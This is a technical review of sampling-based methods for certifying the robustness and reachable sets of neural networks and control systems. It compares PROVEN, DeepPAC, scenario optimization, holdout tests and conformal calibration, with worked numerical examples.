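Anderson and Sojoudi compared the two methods on the PROVEN team's published networks. They added uniform noise to ten randomly chosen images, picked a random rival class for each, and averaged the resulting lower bounds on the margin. On the usual scale, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.1 changes each pixel by up to a tenth of the full range. The table gives results for two of the four MNIST networks at ε = 0.001.

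| Network | Noise radius | PROVEN | Lowest of 25,026 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 20 units | 0.01 | 24.51 | 14.11 |
| | 0.05 | −1.33 | 12.34 |
| | 0.1 | −42.09 | 10.25 |
| | 0.5 | −404.42 | −7.21 |
| 3 layers of 1,024 units | 0.01 | 68.87 | 36.86 |
| | 0.05 | −111.09 | 34.32 |
| | 0.1 | −729.24 | 31.10 |
| | 0.5 | −6,872.3 | 6.89 |

A CIFAR-10 network with five layers of 2,048 units showed the same pattern. At radius 0.001, PROVEN's bound was 48.80 and the sampled minimum was 33.26. At radius 0.01, the bound was −8,717 and the sampled minimum was 32.62.

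Anderson and Sojoudi conclude that PROVEN is tighter for small noise and much looser for large noise, but the advantage at small noise is doubtful. If PROVEN's 24.51 were valid for the same images and rival classes, at least 99.9% of the noisy images would have margins above that level, and a batch of 101 samples would usually lie entirely above it. Yet the lowest margin in 101 samples averaged only 14.28. The two columns therefore don't seem to measure the same thing. The random rival classes may have differed between the methods, or the margins may have had different scales. The mismatch is unlikely to be an accident, because PROVEN's figure at radius 0.01 is 1.7 to 1.9 times the sampled one for all four MNIST networks. Such a mismatch is far too small to explain the differences at large noise.

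Largest certified radii are easier to compare because they don't depend on the scale of the scores. For the four MNIST networks, CROWN's worst-case radii averaged between 0.022 and 0.032. Anderson and Sojoudi also used mixed-integer programming to compute the exact worst-case radius for the two small networks, and found it was about 0.07. The sampled bound at ε = 0.001 was still clearly positive at a radius of 0.1.

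Anderson and Sojoudi had earlier searched for the largest radius that sampling could certify. At ε = 0.001, this radius was about 0.35 for both small networks, while PROVEN certified 0.049 and 0.038. For a network with four layers of 1,024 units, the radius was 0.569, which is 44 times PROVEN's, and for a tanh network of the same size it was 64 times PROVEN's.

Most of this gain comes from replacing the worst input with random noise. For the network with two layers of 20 units, removing the looseness of CROWN's linear bounds raises the radius from 0.027 to the exact worst-case value of 0.07, a factor of about 2.6. Switching to random noise then raises it to 0.35, a further factor of 5. At a radius of 0.35, an adversary could therefore typically find an unsafe input, even though random noise would almost never produce one.

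The search for the largest radius repeatedly halves an interval and draws fresh samples at each step. Each step adds to the failure probability, as trying several values of λ does, but the samples are large enough to more than offset this. With 25,026 samples, a network that fails more often than ε = 0.001 passes a single test with probability about 10⁻¹¹, rather than 10⁻⁵.

PROVEN's linear bound is exact for linear classifiers, and there the radii certified by sampling were only 1.57 to 1.67 times as large as PROVEN's at ε = 0.001. This remaining gap comes from PROVEN's use of Hoeffding's inequality, which subtracts 3.7ρ‖A‖ from the margin of the clean image. The lowest of 25,026 samples with uniform noise typically lies only about 2.3ρ‖A‖ below that margin, a ratio of 1.6. For deep networks, then, nearly all of PROVEN's disadvantage comes from the linear bounds.

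Each figure is an average over ten images, so a positive figure does not mean that all ten are safe. For the larger network in the table, the average at radius 0.5 was 6.89, but Anderson and Sojoudi could certify only 80% of the images. For the smaller network, the average was −7.21, yet they could certify 20%. The averages also do not show which network is safer, because doubling all of a network's scores doubles its margin without changing its decisions. Each certificate concerns only one random rival class, so it does not guarantee that the network classifies the image correctly.

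### Learning a linear model from samples

*Towards Practical Robustness Analysis for DNNs based on PAC-Model Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2021) presents DeepPAC, which combines sampling with a linear bound. DeepPAC fits an affine function of the input to the sampled margins, minimizing the largest error t at any sample. By the scenario theorem, the true margin is within t of this function with probability at least 1 − ε. DeepPAC then takes the function's lowest value over the whole noise box and subtracts t. If the result is positive, the network passes.

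The affine function has a coefficient for every pixel and every rival class, so the sample size grows with the number of pixels. For MNIST, the fitting problem has 7,065 variables, and solving it ran out of memory at 10 gigabytes even with the very lax tolerance ε = 0.4. Li and colleagues therefore fit one rival class at a time and used a fresh batch of samples to refine only the most important coefficients. These shortcuts let them apply DeepPAC to ImageNet classifiers with about 25 million parameters.

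Anderson and Sojoudi compared DeepPAC with the sampled minimum on a small network with two inputs and two outputs, averaging over ten clean inputs. The two bounds were close for small noise. At a radius of 0.4, the sampled minimum still certified the network on average, while DeepPAC's bound did not.

By definition, DeepPAC's affine function minus t lies at or below the true margin at every sample, including the least safe one. Its lowest value over the box therefore cannot exceed the sampled minimum, so DeepPAC's bound on r̄(ε) is never tighter than the simpler rule's bound from the same samples.

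Li and colleagues judge Anderson and Sojoudi's rule by a different aim and reach the opposite conclusion. They point out that the rule amounts to fitting a constant instead of an affine function, and call such models "too weak" to describe a network's behaviour. Their evidence comes from adversarial attacks on twelve MNIST networks. PROVERO, a purely statistical test, often passed noise radii above 100 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, but attacks found misclassified images at smaller radii. DeepPAC's radii mostly fell between the largest radius that a formal verifier could prove safe and the smallest at which an attack succeeded.

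The statistical test allows rare failures, so this is not a defect when the noise is random. DeepPAC's radii are better estimates of worst-case robustness because its affine function extrapolates to corners of the box that no sample reaches. They are still estimates, though, because the affine function may be wrong on a fraction ε of the inputs.

The extrapolation can help find adversarial examples. Li and colleagues tested a commercial image-recognition service with a photograph of a dandelion, using 49,600 samples at ε = 0.01 and 99.9% confidence. DeepPAC could not certify the photograph, but the least safe corner according to its affine function was a real adversarial example, which the service labelled "sky". The sampled minimum needs only 688 samples for the same ε and confidence, but it doesn't indicate where to look for failures.

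### A test from aviation

The exact sample size is older than the scenario framework for neural networks. In *Randomized approach to verification of neural networks*, Zakrzewski (2004) wanted to verify networks that might be used in commercial aircraft, for example to estimate the amount of fuel in a tank. Testing every point of a grid is impractical when a network has many inputs. Even a coarse grid with 21 values per input has about 1.67 × 10¹³ points for ten inputs, according to the patent application *Method and apparatus for randomized verification of neural nets* (Zakrzewski, 2004).

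The alternative is to draw M random inputs and accept the network only if no output violates a limit fixed in advance. This leads to the same condition as above, (1 − ε)^M ≤ δ. Zakrzewski also gives a Bayesian version, which initially treats every failure probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After M samples without a violation, the probability that the failure probability exceeds ε is (1 − ε)^(M+1), so the Bayesian test needs one fewer sample.

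The patent application shows that Zakrzewski's method never needed the Bayesian assumption, although Anderson and Sojoudi say it depends on that assumption and present their own method as a way to avoid it. Zakrzewski's test also needs less than half as many samples as their formula, though they stress that the number of samples grows in the same way for both methods.

On the four MNIST networks, both methods certified the same percentage of images at every noise level and tolerance. If both used the same samples, these percentages had to match, because the lowest sampled level is nonnegative exactly when every sample is safe.

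Unlike the binary test, the minimum also gives a margin. For the larger network in the table above, the bound falls from 36.86 to 31.10 and then to 6.89 as the noise radius grows from 0.01 to 0.1 and 0.5. The binary test gives an image the same pass until the first failure appears. Zakrzewski suggests a similar approach, in which one responds to a failed test by choosing new limits wide enough to include the largest error observed so far. A limit chosen after seeing the samples needs its own justification, which the three-step argument for the exact sample size already provides.

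This is arguably ordinary statistical testing, and Anderson and Sojoudi concede that the rule coincides with a heuristic one might try first. They reply that the rule gives a continuous margin and that their framework proves it optimal. The margin is an advantage, but the proof is less impressive than it sounds, because it covers only sets that contain every sample, and for those it takes one sentence. A method that discards the worst few samples can obtain a higher bound, as the segmentation methods in a later section do. For certification alone, the framework adds little to the older test beyond the margin. It is more useful to people who also want to localize the outputs, because it shows how many extra samples a compact set needs and how much such a set lowers the safety level.

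### Very small tolerances

For small ε, the sample size is close to ln(1/δ)/ε. Zakrzewski cites 10⁻⁹ as a typical permitted failure probability for civilian aircraft. With ε = 10⁻⁹ and δ = 10⁻⁶, the test requires 1.38 × 10¹⁰ samples, all without a failure. Chernoff's inequality, a general bound for estimating probabilities, would require far more, 6.91 × 10¹⁸, because its sample size grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

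Anderson and Sojoudi's laptop ran 25,026 images through a network with two layers of 1,024 units in about 1.1 seconds. At that rate, 1.38 × 10¹⁰ samples would take a week, so computing time isn't necessarily the obstacle. A greater difficulty is that the network fails the test if even one sample fails. A network with a true failure probability of 10⁻¹⁰, a tenth of the allowed maximum, would pass only about a quarter of the time. To pass nine times out of ten, its failure probability would have to be about 130 times lower than the maximum.

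The assumed noise distribution also matters more when ε is smaller. A slight error in the noise model changes little at ε = 0.1, but at ε = 10⁻⁹ the result depends on inputs so rare that nobody may ever have measured how often they occur.

### Sampling a shallower network

When a test needs millions of samples, the time per sample matters. Anderson and Sojoudi propose a hybrid that evaluates only the first few layers exactly and replaces the rest with linear bounds of the kind CROWN uses.

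1. Choose how many of the K layers to keep, say k.
2. Bound each output of the full network from below and above by affine functions of the values at layer k.
3. Where an output has a positive weight in the safety level, use its lower bound. Where the weight is negative, use its upper bound.

This gives a shallower network f′ whose safety level is never higher than that of f on the same input. So if f′ reaches level r with probability at least 1 − ε, f does too, and the lowest sampled level of f′ is a valid bound for f. The method is ordinary sampling when every layer is kept, and f′ would be the linear function that PROVEN starts from if none were.

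If all layers are equally wide, the time per sample falls to about k/K of its original value. Anderson and Sojoudi tested the method on random ReLU networks with 3 to 25 layers, 250 units per hidden layer, and ten inputs and outputs. With a fixed small k, sampling became nearly 100 times faster. When k grew like the logarithm or the square root of K, it became almost ten times faster. They describe the loss in the bound as minimal and roughly constant across depths.

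Trained image classifiers would probably lose more than this. On the MNIST network with three layers of 1,024 units, linear bounds through the whole network gave −729 at radius 0.1, while sampling gave 31. The hybrid avoids some of this looseness by keeping the first layers exact, but the linear bounds on the remaining layers must still hold for every input in the noise box.

Computing the linear bounds also takes time. On that MNIST network, PROVEN took 2.4 to 3.1 seconds per image, and Weng and colleagues report that the probabilistic step adds very little to the time needed for the bounds. Running 25,026 samples through the full network took about 2 seconds, so at ε = 0.001 the hybrid would probably have been slower than ordinary sampling. At ε = 10⁻⁶, which requires 11.5 million samples, ordinary sampling would take about a quarter of an hour per image, and the hybrid could save most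 of that time.

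## Sampled reachable sets without convexity or a known input distribution

In control engineering, a system's reachable set is the set of all states it can be in at a given time. If X consists of the starting state and the disturbances, and f simulates the system up to that time, the reachable set is the output set O. *Estimating Reachable Sets with Scenario Optimization* (Devonport and Arcak, 2020) estimates it with the smallest ellipsoid that contains the sampled final states.

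### The smallest ellipsoid

For sampled states y₁, ..., y_N with n coordinates each, the program is

minimize −log det A
subject to ‖Ayⱼ − c‖ ≤ 1 for j = 1, ..., N

The symmetric matrix A determines the ellipsoid's shape, and the vector c then fixes its position. The volume is proportional to 1/det A, so the program returns the ellipsoid of smallest volume that contains every sample. It is convex because the safety level doesn't appear in it. A has n(n + 1)/2 free entries and c has n, which gives the sample size

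N ≥ (1/ε)(e/(e − 1))(ln(1/δ) + n(n + 1)/2 + n)

The factor e/(e − 1), where e is Euler's number, is about 1.58. An ellipsoid whose axes are parallel to the coordinate axes needs fewer samples because it has only 2n parameters.

Devonport and Arcak's example is a powered leg brace that helps its user stand up from a chair in 3.5 seconds. The model has six state variables and 12 parameters that depend on the user's weight, which may vary by 5%. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 10⁻⁹, the formula requires 1,510 simulations, or 1,036 for axis-aligned ellipsoids. Running the 1,510 simulations took an hour and 16 minutes, and fitting took 24 seconds. They fitted ellipsoids of both kinds at three moments and tested them on 46,052 further simulations. Each ellipsoid contained between 99.3% and 99.8% of the states, above the required 95%.

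These percentages measure how well the ellipsoids localize the state. Showing that the user is safe requires a separate check that no ellipsoid contains an unsafe state, such as a fall. The smallest ellipsoid may contain one even if the system never reaches it, as with the disc that fails to certify the two-neuron network. Each ellipsoid also covers only one moment, so the times in between remain unchecked. With a tolerance of 5% at each of three moments, up to 15% of the runs may lie outside at least one ellipsoid.

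Mejia, Devonport and Arcak (2021) presented *DaDRA*, a software library for such estimates, and checked safety by eye. They simulated a drone that had to fly a clover-leaf path around a forbidden cylinder and adjusted its controller until the estimated reachable set no longer touched the cylinder.

### Level sets of the Christoffel function

An ellipsoid cannot match the shape of a set of outputs that bends or has a hole. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with Christoffel Functions* (Devonport, Yang and colleagues, 2021) fits a polynomial instead.

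1. Choose an order k and list all products of the coordinates of y up to degree k. For a single number y and k = 2, the list is z(y) = (1, y, y²).
2. Average the matrix z(yⱼ)z(yⱼ)ᵀ over the samples and call the result M.
3. Compute q(y) = z(y)ᵀM⁻¹z(y), the inverse Christoffel function.
4. Let α be the highest value of q at any sample. The surrogate set contains every y with q(y) ≤ α.

q(y) is the largest value that the square of a degree-k polynomial can take at y if that square averages 1 over the samples. It is small where there are many samples nearby, because a polynomial that is large at y is also large at those samples, and q(y) grows quickly as y moves away from the samples.

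Take the four samples −2, −1, 1 and 2. Order 1 gives q(y) = 1 + y²/2.5, which is highest at ±2, so the set is the whole interval from −2 to 2. For order 2, the averages of y² and y⁴ are 2.5 and 8.5, and the formula becomes

q(y) = (4y⁴ − 16.4y² + 34)/9

This equals 2.4 at ±1 and 3.6 at ±2, so α = 3.6. At 0 it is about 3.78, which is above α, so the set splits into two intervals, from −2 to −0.32 and from 0.32 to 2.

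The guarantee comes from learning theory and doesn't require convexity. It applies to any set that contains all the samples and belongs to a class with a finite VC dimension m, a measure of how flexible the class is:

N ≥ (5/ε)(ln(4/δ) + m ln(40/ε))

Here m is the number of coefficients in a polynomial of degree 2k in n variables, and it grows quickly with n and k. Devonport and colleagues applied the method to the Duffing oscillator, a chaotic system with two state variables. With order 10, ε = 0.05 and δ = 10⁻⁹, they needed 156,626 samples. The fitted set closely followed the bent cloud of samples and excluded an empty region inside it.

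For a drone model with six state variables, order 4 required 2,009,600 samples. Keeping only the drone's horizontal position and altitude reduced this to 32,292, and the computing time on a laptop fell from 77 minutes to 78 seconds. The resulting set was also slightly tighter.

### Counting supporting samples afterwards

Dietrich, Devonport and Arcak (2024), in *Nonconvex Scenario Optimization for Data-Driven Reachability*, don't fix the sample size in advance. They fit a set, count the samples s that support it, and then calculate

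ε = 1 − (δ / (N · C(N, s)))^(1/(N − s))

where C(N, s) is the binomial coefficient, as before. This formula holds for nonconvex programs, and a slightly sharper version applies when the program is convex in its parameters.

The simplest sets are tilings, which divide the plane into squares and keep every square that contains a sample. One sample from each occupied square is enough to determine the set. For the Duffing oscillator, 1,000 samples occupied 67 squares, which gave ε = 0.251. With 5,000 samples, ε fell to 0.078. Smaller squares would follow the outputs more closely, but more of them would be occupied, which would raise ε.

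They also built sets from two radial basis functions, which are smooth bumps. The set for 1,000 samples had only 19 supporting samples, and they report ε = 0.118. They found those 19 by removing each sample in turn and refitting the set, which took 7 minutes, compared with under 2 seconds for the tiling.

### Testing a finished set

Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method*, extend the fresh-batch test described earlier to allow misses. They fit a set by any method, then count how many of M fresh samples fall outside it.

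The convex theorem needs convexity because the same samples both shape the set and certify it, and convexity limits how many of them can support the solution. In a holdout test, the set is already fixed when the fresh samples arrive. Each of them misses the set with the same unknown probability, so the number of misses follows a binomial distribution, whatever the shape of the set. If k samples miss, ε is the solution of

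C(M, 0)(1 − ε)^M + C(M, 1)ε(1 − ε)^(M−1) + ... + C(M, k)ε^k(1 − ε)^(M−k) = δ

With no misses, this is the earlier condition (1 − ε)^M = δ. The table compares sample sizes for ε = 0.05 and δ = 10⁻⁹.

| Method | Two outputs | Six outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest ellipsoid, formula above | 814 | 1,510 |
| Smallest ellipsoid, binomial bound for convex programs | about 620 | about 1,390 |
| Christoffel set of order 4 | 32,292 | 2,009,600 |
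| Christoffel set of order 10 | 156,626 | about 154 million |
| Holdout test with no misses, any shape | 405 | 405 |
| Holdout test with five misses, any shape | about 660 | about 660 |

The holdout figures don't include the samples used for fitting. For an ellipse in the plane, the convex theorem needs about as many samples in total as the holdout test, because its 620 samples are used for both the fit and the guarantee. For flexible shapes, the holdout test needs far fewer samples.

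In the Christoffel experiment on the Duffing oscillator, Devonport and colleagues checked their set on 46,052 fresh samples, and the accuracy they report corresponds to a single miss. The general inequality they used only bounds the miss rate below about 0.01. The binomial formula gives a bound of 0.00052 at δ = 10⁻⁹, nearly 100 times smaller than the 0.05 that the original theorem guaranteed from more than three times as many samples.

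In the 2025 experiments, Dietrich and colleagues divided 3,000 samples between fitting and testing. For the Duffing oscillator, an even split gave ε = 0.018 in about 15 seconds, while counting supporting samples gave 0.035 in 22 minutes. For the drone, the best split gave 0.019 in under a minute, while counting supporting samples gave 0.051 in five and a half hours. When only ten samples were used for fitting, the set was too small, and when only ten were used for testing, the test proved almost nothing.

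Because the test tolerates misses, it can also certify networks that sometimes produce unsafe outputs. In the two-neuron example with the safe set y₁ + y₂ ≤ 1.9, 5.1% of the outputs are unsafe. Suppose we use the safe half-plane itself as the surrogate set and test it on 1,000 fresh outputs. At δ = 10⁻⁵, the test proves ε = 0.1 if there are at most 61 misses. About 51 are expected, so the test succeeds more than nine times in ten.

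Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026), in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis*, recommend the holdout test for a tight bound with few assumptions. They also consider scenario programs that discard some samples. For a single safety level, the same binomial condition allows the 61 lowest of 1,000 sampled levels to be discarded. In this example, the lowest remaining level is typically about 0.02, while the lowest of all 1,000 is about −0.1.

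### Why coverage doesn't become containment

One might hope to turn an ε-cover into a superset by enlarging it a little. Dietrich and colleagues' 2025 paper explains why this fails in many dimensions. Suppose the input is uniform on a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions, and the distance by which the output lies outside the set changes at a rate of at most L as the input moves. Even if the output leaves the set with probability only ε, it can leave by as much as

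Lε^(1/d)

This happens if all the bad inputs lie in one small ball, with the worst at its centre. For ε = 0.05 the excess is 0.22L in two dimensions and 0.74L in ten. Reducing the excess to γ takes about (L/γ)^d samples.

Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* that no estimator avoids this kind of growth. They require every reachable state to lie close to the estimated set and every part of that set to lie close to a reachable state. For example, a system might have six state variables, dynamics that can stretch distances by a factor of e, and a required accuracy of a tenth of the starting set's radius. At δ = 10⁻⁹, their bound implies that with fewer than about 63 million independent samples, every method fails too often on some system of this kind.

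*GenCtrl* (2026), which presents a toolkit for generative models, states a stronger guarantee than the theorem it adapts. The theorem guarantees only that a sampled set contains a region of probability 1 − ε, whereas the paper says that the set contains the true reachable set with probability 1 − δ.

### A finite list of distributions

All these guarantees concern the distribution that the samples came from. Devonport and colleagues point out in their Christoffel paper that in reachability studies this distribution is often just a convenient way of choosing test cases. In that case, ε is not the probability of any event when the system is in use.

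As with the lowest-sample rule, Anderson and Sojoudi draw one batch from each of q candidate distributions, such as camera noise by day, at dusk and at night. They then fit an ε-cover to each batch and take the union of the covers. The union contains the cover for whichever candidate is the true distribution, so the union is also an ε-cover. With a failure probability of δ/q for each fit, using discs in the plane and three candidates requires 625 samples from each candidate when ε = 0.05 and δ = 10⁻⁵.

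Dividing δ by q ensures that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the union has coverage of at least 1 − ε for all the candidates at once. This is stronger than a guarantee for a single fixed candidate, which doesn't require the division. It also implies the same coverage for any mixture of the candidates. If 70% of the photographs come from daytime and 30% from night, the coverage is the weighted average of two numbers that are both at least 1 − ε.

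### Any distribution close to the sampled one

A finite list is less useful for gradual changes, such as a sensor that drifts. *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees* (Pantazis and Chong, 2026) allows any distribution within a given Wasserstein distance μ of the sampled one. This distance is the smallest average distance that the outcomes of one distribution must move to turn it into the other.

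Each outcome here is a whole trajectory, with a state for every time step. Pantazis and Chong fit one set per step and count a trajectory as a miss if it leaves any of them. For balls with centres c_k and radii r_k, they minimize the sum of the radii plus ρ times the sum of the slacks ξᵢ, subject to

‖x_k − c_k‖ ≤ r_k + ξᵢ

for every step k and every trajectory x within distance R of the i-th sampled one. The slack ξᵢ is the amount by which that trajectory may stay outside.

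The user chooses ρ and R. A large ρ heavily penalizes samples left outside the sets, so the sets grow until they contain every sample, as in Devonport and Arcak's program. With a single time step, shrinking the ball's radius by a small amount adds ρ times that amount to the penalty for each sample outside, so at most 1/ρ samples end up outside, or 100 for ρ = 0.01. The radius R adds a safety margin. If the ball must contain every sample and both distances are Euclidean, its radius grows by exactly R.

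After solving the program, one counts the samples that touch the boundary or leave the sets under some allowed perturbation. This count gives a bound ε̄ on the probability that a new trajectory could leave the sets under a perturbation of size R. The guarantee for changed distributions then follows in three steps.

1. With confidence 1 − δ, at most a share ε̄ of the trajectories from the original distribution lie so close to the boundary that a move of length R could take them outside.
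2. One can turn the original distribution into the new one by moving trajectories an average distance of at most μ. By Markov's inequality, at most a share μ/R of them move farther than R.
3. A trajectory that ends up outside either started close to the boundary or moved farther than R. The probability of a miss under the new distribution is therefore at most

ε̄ + μ/R

A larger R reduces the second term but enlarges the sets.

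In simulations of a system with two state variables over 25 steps, Pantazis and Chong fitted balls, ellipsoids and zonotopes (symmetric polytopes) to 500 or 1,000 trajectories. The measured miss rate was always below the proven bound. Zonotopes fitted more tightly but needed more samples for the same guarantee. In a second experiment, they shifted the distribution's means slightly and increased its spread parameters by about 5%. The bound held again on 3,000 trajectories from the new distribution.

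This is a mild test, since the bound has to hold for the worst distribution within distance μ and they tried only one. They used μ = 0.0243 but don't state R for this experiment. If R were 0.03, the size of the perturbations in the first experiment, μ/R would be 0.81 and the guarantee would be almost useless. Keeping μ/R at 0.05 requires R ≈ 0.49, which is a large margin when most starting states lie within 0.6 of zero.

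The theorem also assumes that samples land exactly on a set's boundary with probability zero. ReLU networks can violate this for sets with flat sides. In the two-neuron network, half of the probability lies on one edge of the output triangle. μ measures the change in the outputs, so if only the change in the inputs is known, one must multiply that change by the largest factor by which the network can stretch distances.

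### What better shapes do to the safety bound

Because the safety level is affine, r̂ depends only on how far the set extends towards the unsafe side. If the safety level in the four-sample example is y + 3, the interval from −2 to 2 and the two separate intervals both have a lowest level of 1, so removing the gap does not change r̂. A tiling can give a worse bound than a half-space, because its squares extend beyond the sample with the lowest safety level.

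A more realistic case in the Christoffel paper is a traffic model in which more cars at the start, or a larger inflow, never lead to fewer cars later. Two simulations, one with the lowest values and one with the highest, therefore give opposite corners of the tightest box that contains the whole reachable set. For the last two road segments, the Christoffel set is a slanted shape that fills only part of this box.

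Suppose safety requires the total traffic on these two segments to stay below a limit. The worst point of the box is its upper corner, and the road can reach it, so the box gives r* exactly. The slanted set can improve on this only by leaving out rare outputs near that corner. If safety instead limits the difference between the two segments, the worst point is a corner that the road may never reach, and the slanted set raises the bound. Holes and bends matter when the unsafe region is an obstacle that the outputs surround or pass around, like the drone's cylinder, but a half-space cannot describe such a safe set.

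Protecting against a changed distribution lowers r̂. For half-spaces, using a margin R means subtracting R times the dual norm of a from the lowest sampled level. With μ = 0.0243 and a of length 1, a margin of R = 0.243 lowers the bound by 0.243 and adds 0.1 to the tolerated miss rate.

The level of a union of covers is the lowest level among its members. If the covers for day, dusk and night have levels of 2, 1.2 and −0.3, the union has level −0.3, and better covers for day and dusk wouldn't raise it. To certify the camera, an engineer would have to find a better cover for night or rule out using the camera at night.

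## Boxes and inflated hulls for image-segmentation networks

A semantic segmentation network gives every pixel of an image a label, such as road, pedestrian or sky. For each pixel it computes one score per class and assigns the class with the highest score. The output is therefore far larger than in the earlier examples. BiSeNet, a network that labels street scenes from the CamVid dataset, outputs 12 scores for each of 720 × 960 pixels, or 8,294,400 numbers per image.

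Navid Hashemi, Samuel Sasaki and colleagues at Vanderbilt University constructed ε-covers for outputs of this size in two papers: *Scaling Data-Driven Probabilistic Robustness Analysis for Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks* (NeurIPS 2025) and *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (preprint, September 2025). Both methods start from one image and a set of allowed perturbations, randomly sample perturbations from that set, and determine which pixels keep their labels.

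### All labels at once

A pixel keeps its label if the score of its original class stays above the scores of the 11 other classes. A CamVid image has 691,200 pixels, so its safe set has about 7.6 million flat faces. Certifying each pixel separately and combining the results with a union bound is impractical. If each pixel changes its label with probability at most 0.001, the union bound on the probability that at least one changes is 691, which is useless because a probability is never above 1. To guarantee all the labels together with probability 0.999, each pixel's failure probability would have to be below 1.4 × 10⁻⁹. At 99.7% confidence, the lowest-sample rule would then need about 13 billion samples.

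Fitting one box around all the outputs takes too many samples if the scenario program can move every side freely. The box then has two parameters per coordinate, about 16.6 million in total, and at ε = 0.001 the general formula requires 33 billion samples. Hashemi and colleagues avoid this by fixing the box's centre and proportions in advance, which leaves only its size to determine.

### Calibrating the size of a box

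The technique for choosing the size is conformal inference, also known as conformal prediction.

1. Draw t training perturbations and run the network on each. For every output coordinate k, let c(k) be the average value and τ_k the largest deviation from it. (A tiny minimum value for τ_k prevents division by zero.)
2. Draw m fresh calibration perturbations. Give each output y a single number, its nonconformity score, which is the largest scaled deviation over all coordinates:

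R = max over k of |y(k) − c(k)| / τ_k

3. Sort the m nonconformity scores and take the ℓ-th smallest, R_ℓ.
4. The surrogate output set is the box of all y with |y(k) − c(k)| ≤ τ_k R_ℓ for every k.

Suppose the output has two coordinates, with c = (1, 5) and τ = (2, 0.5). The output (2, 5.4) has scaled deviations of 0.5 and 0.8, so R is the larger of these, 0.8. If R_ℓ = 1.2, the box is [−1.4, 3.4] × [4.4, 5.6]. An output lies in the box exactly when its R is at most R_ℓ, so we only need to bound R, even when the output has millions of coordinates.

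The guarantee follows from the order of the calibration scores.

1. Let F(r) be the probability that a fresh output has a nonconformity score of at most r. If the scores have a continuous distribution, the values F(R) for the m calibration outputs are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.
2. The box's coverage is F(R_ℓ), the ℓ-th smallest of m uniform numbers. Its distribution is the beta distribution with parameters ℓ and m + 1 − ℓ, which has mean ℓ/(m + 1).
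3. The coverage is at most 1 − ε only if at most m − ℓ of the uniform numbers exceed 1 − ε. The probability of this is the binomial sum from the holdout test, with m samples and m − ℓ misses.

This sum is the failure probability δ. For most of their experiments, Hashemi and colleagues use m = 8,000, ℓ = 7,999 and ε = 0.001. The sum then has two terms:

0.999⁸⁰⁰⁰ + 8,000 × 0.001 × 0.999⁷⁹⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0003 + 0.0027 = 0.003

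So the box has coverage of at least 0.999 with confidence 0.997, whatever the network and however many coordinates it outputs.

The usual form of conformal prediction sets ℓ to (m + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, and gives a weaker guarantee, with coverage of 1 − ε only on average over the calibration draws. With 8,000 samples, ℓ is 7,993, and about 45% of draws would produce a box with coverage below 0.999. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) also uses the stronger form, which holds for the particular set computed.

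A holdout test counts the misses for a fixed set, whereas conformal calibration fixes the number of misses and adjusts the size of the set to match. Calibration therefore can't fail, but it may produce a box too large to be useful.

Hashemi and colleagues checked the box on a network with 60 hidden layers and two outputs, using m = 200,000 and ℓ = 199,998. Such a box should miss 3 outputs in 200,001 on average, or 0.0015%. In their test, 0.0013% of a million new outputs fell outside the box.

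As the number of coordinates grows, the box keeps its coverage but has to become wider. If the 8,294,400 scores of a CamVid image were independent and Gaussian, a box containing all of them with probability 0.999 would extend 6.4 standard deviations in each direction, compared with 3.3 for a single score.

### From score intervals to labels

The box gives every pixel an interval for each class. If one class's interval lies entirely above all the others, the pixel has the same label throughout the box. Hashemi and colleagues call the pixel robust if this label is the original one and non-robust if it is different. If no interval lies entirely above the others, they call the pixel unknown.

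The lowest safety level over the box is the lower end for the original class minus the upper end for a rival class. One ε-cover gives all 7.6 million of these levels, so there is no need to divide ε among them.

A box cannot represent scores that change together. Suppose a shadow lowers a pixel's scores for road and pavement by the same amount, from (5, 3) to (2, 0). Road's margin over pavement stays at 2, but the smallest box around these outputs is [2, 5] × [0, 3]. That box contains the point (2, 3), where the margin is −1, so the pixel counts as unknown. The two refinements below aim to give the surrogate output set a better shape.

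### A surrogate network and its error

The NeurIPS paper uses a *surrogate network*, a small network g that imitates the original network f. It is not itself a surrogate output set, but only helps to construct one. VeriVITAL's *Probabilistic Verification Theory*, the group's documentation for its verification software, describes the steps:

1. Train a small ReLU network g to approximate f on the perturbed images.
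2. Compute a superset G of everything g can output, with a layer-by-layer method of the kind described earlier for small networks.
3. Calibrate a box B for the error f(x) − g(x), in the same way as for raw outputs.
4. Let C consist of all sums of a point in G and a point in B.

Since f(x) = g(x) + (f(x) − g(x)), the output lies in C whenever the error lies in B. So C is an ε-cover with the same confidence as B. The guarantee holds even if g imitates f poorly, but B is then larger. If g always outputs the average c, the method reduces to the plain box.

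The safety level over C is easy to compute because the lowest margin over C is the sum of the lowest margins over G and B. If B allows errors of up to σᵢ and σⱼ in the scores of classes i and j, the lowest margin over C is the lowest margin over G minus (σᵢ + σⱼ). An accurate surrogate network keeps σᵢ + σⱼ small.

A small network cannot easily output eight million numbers, so Hashemi and colleagues first reduce the output by principal component analysis. They find the direction in which the training outputs vary most, subtract that variation from every output, and repeat this N times. The surrogate network then predicts only N coefficients, which a matrix converts back into a full set of scores. The calibration accounts for any information lost in the reduction because that loss becomes part of the error.

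Step 2 has the same difficulty as all superset methods. If thousands of pixels can change independently, the input set to analyse is large even for a small network. According to VeriVITAL, the software reverts to the plain box when the perturbation has very many dimensions.

### Clipping outputs to a convex hull

The preprint does without a trained surrogate network.

1. Run f on the training perturbations and reduce each output to N coefficients, as before.
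2. Take the convex hull of these points, which is the set of all their weighted averages.
3. For any new perturbation, run f, reduce the output, and move it to the nearest point of the hull if it lies outside. Convert the result back into a full set of scores and call it g(x).
4. Calibrate a box for the error f(x) − g(x), and add it to the hull.

Hashemi and colleagues still call g a surrogate model, but it saves no computation, since computing g(x) requires running f first. Its purpose is to produce outputs that always lie in a known set, the hull. Because the hull contains them by construction, there is no need to analyze the network's layers, and the number of perturbed pixels matters little.

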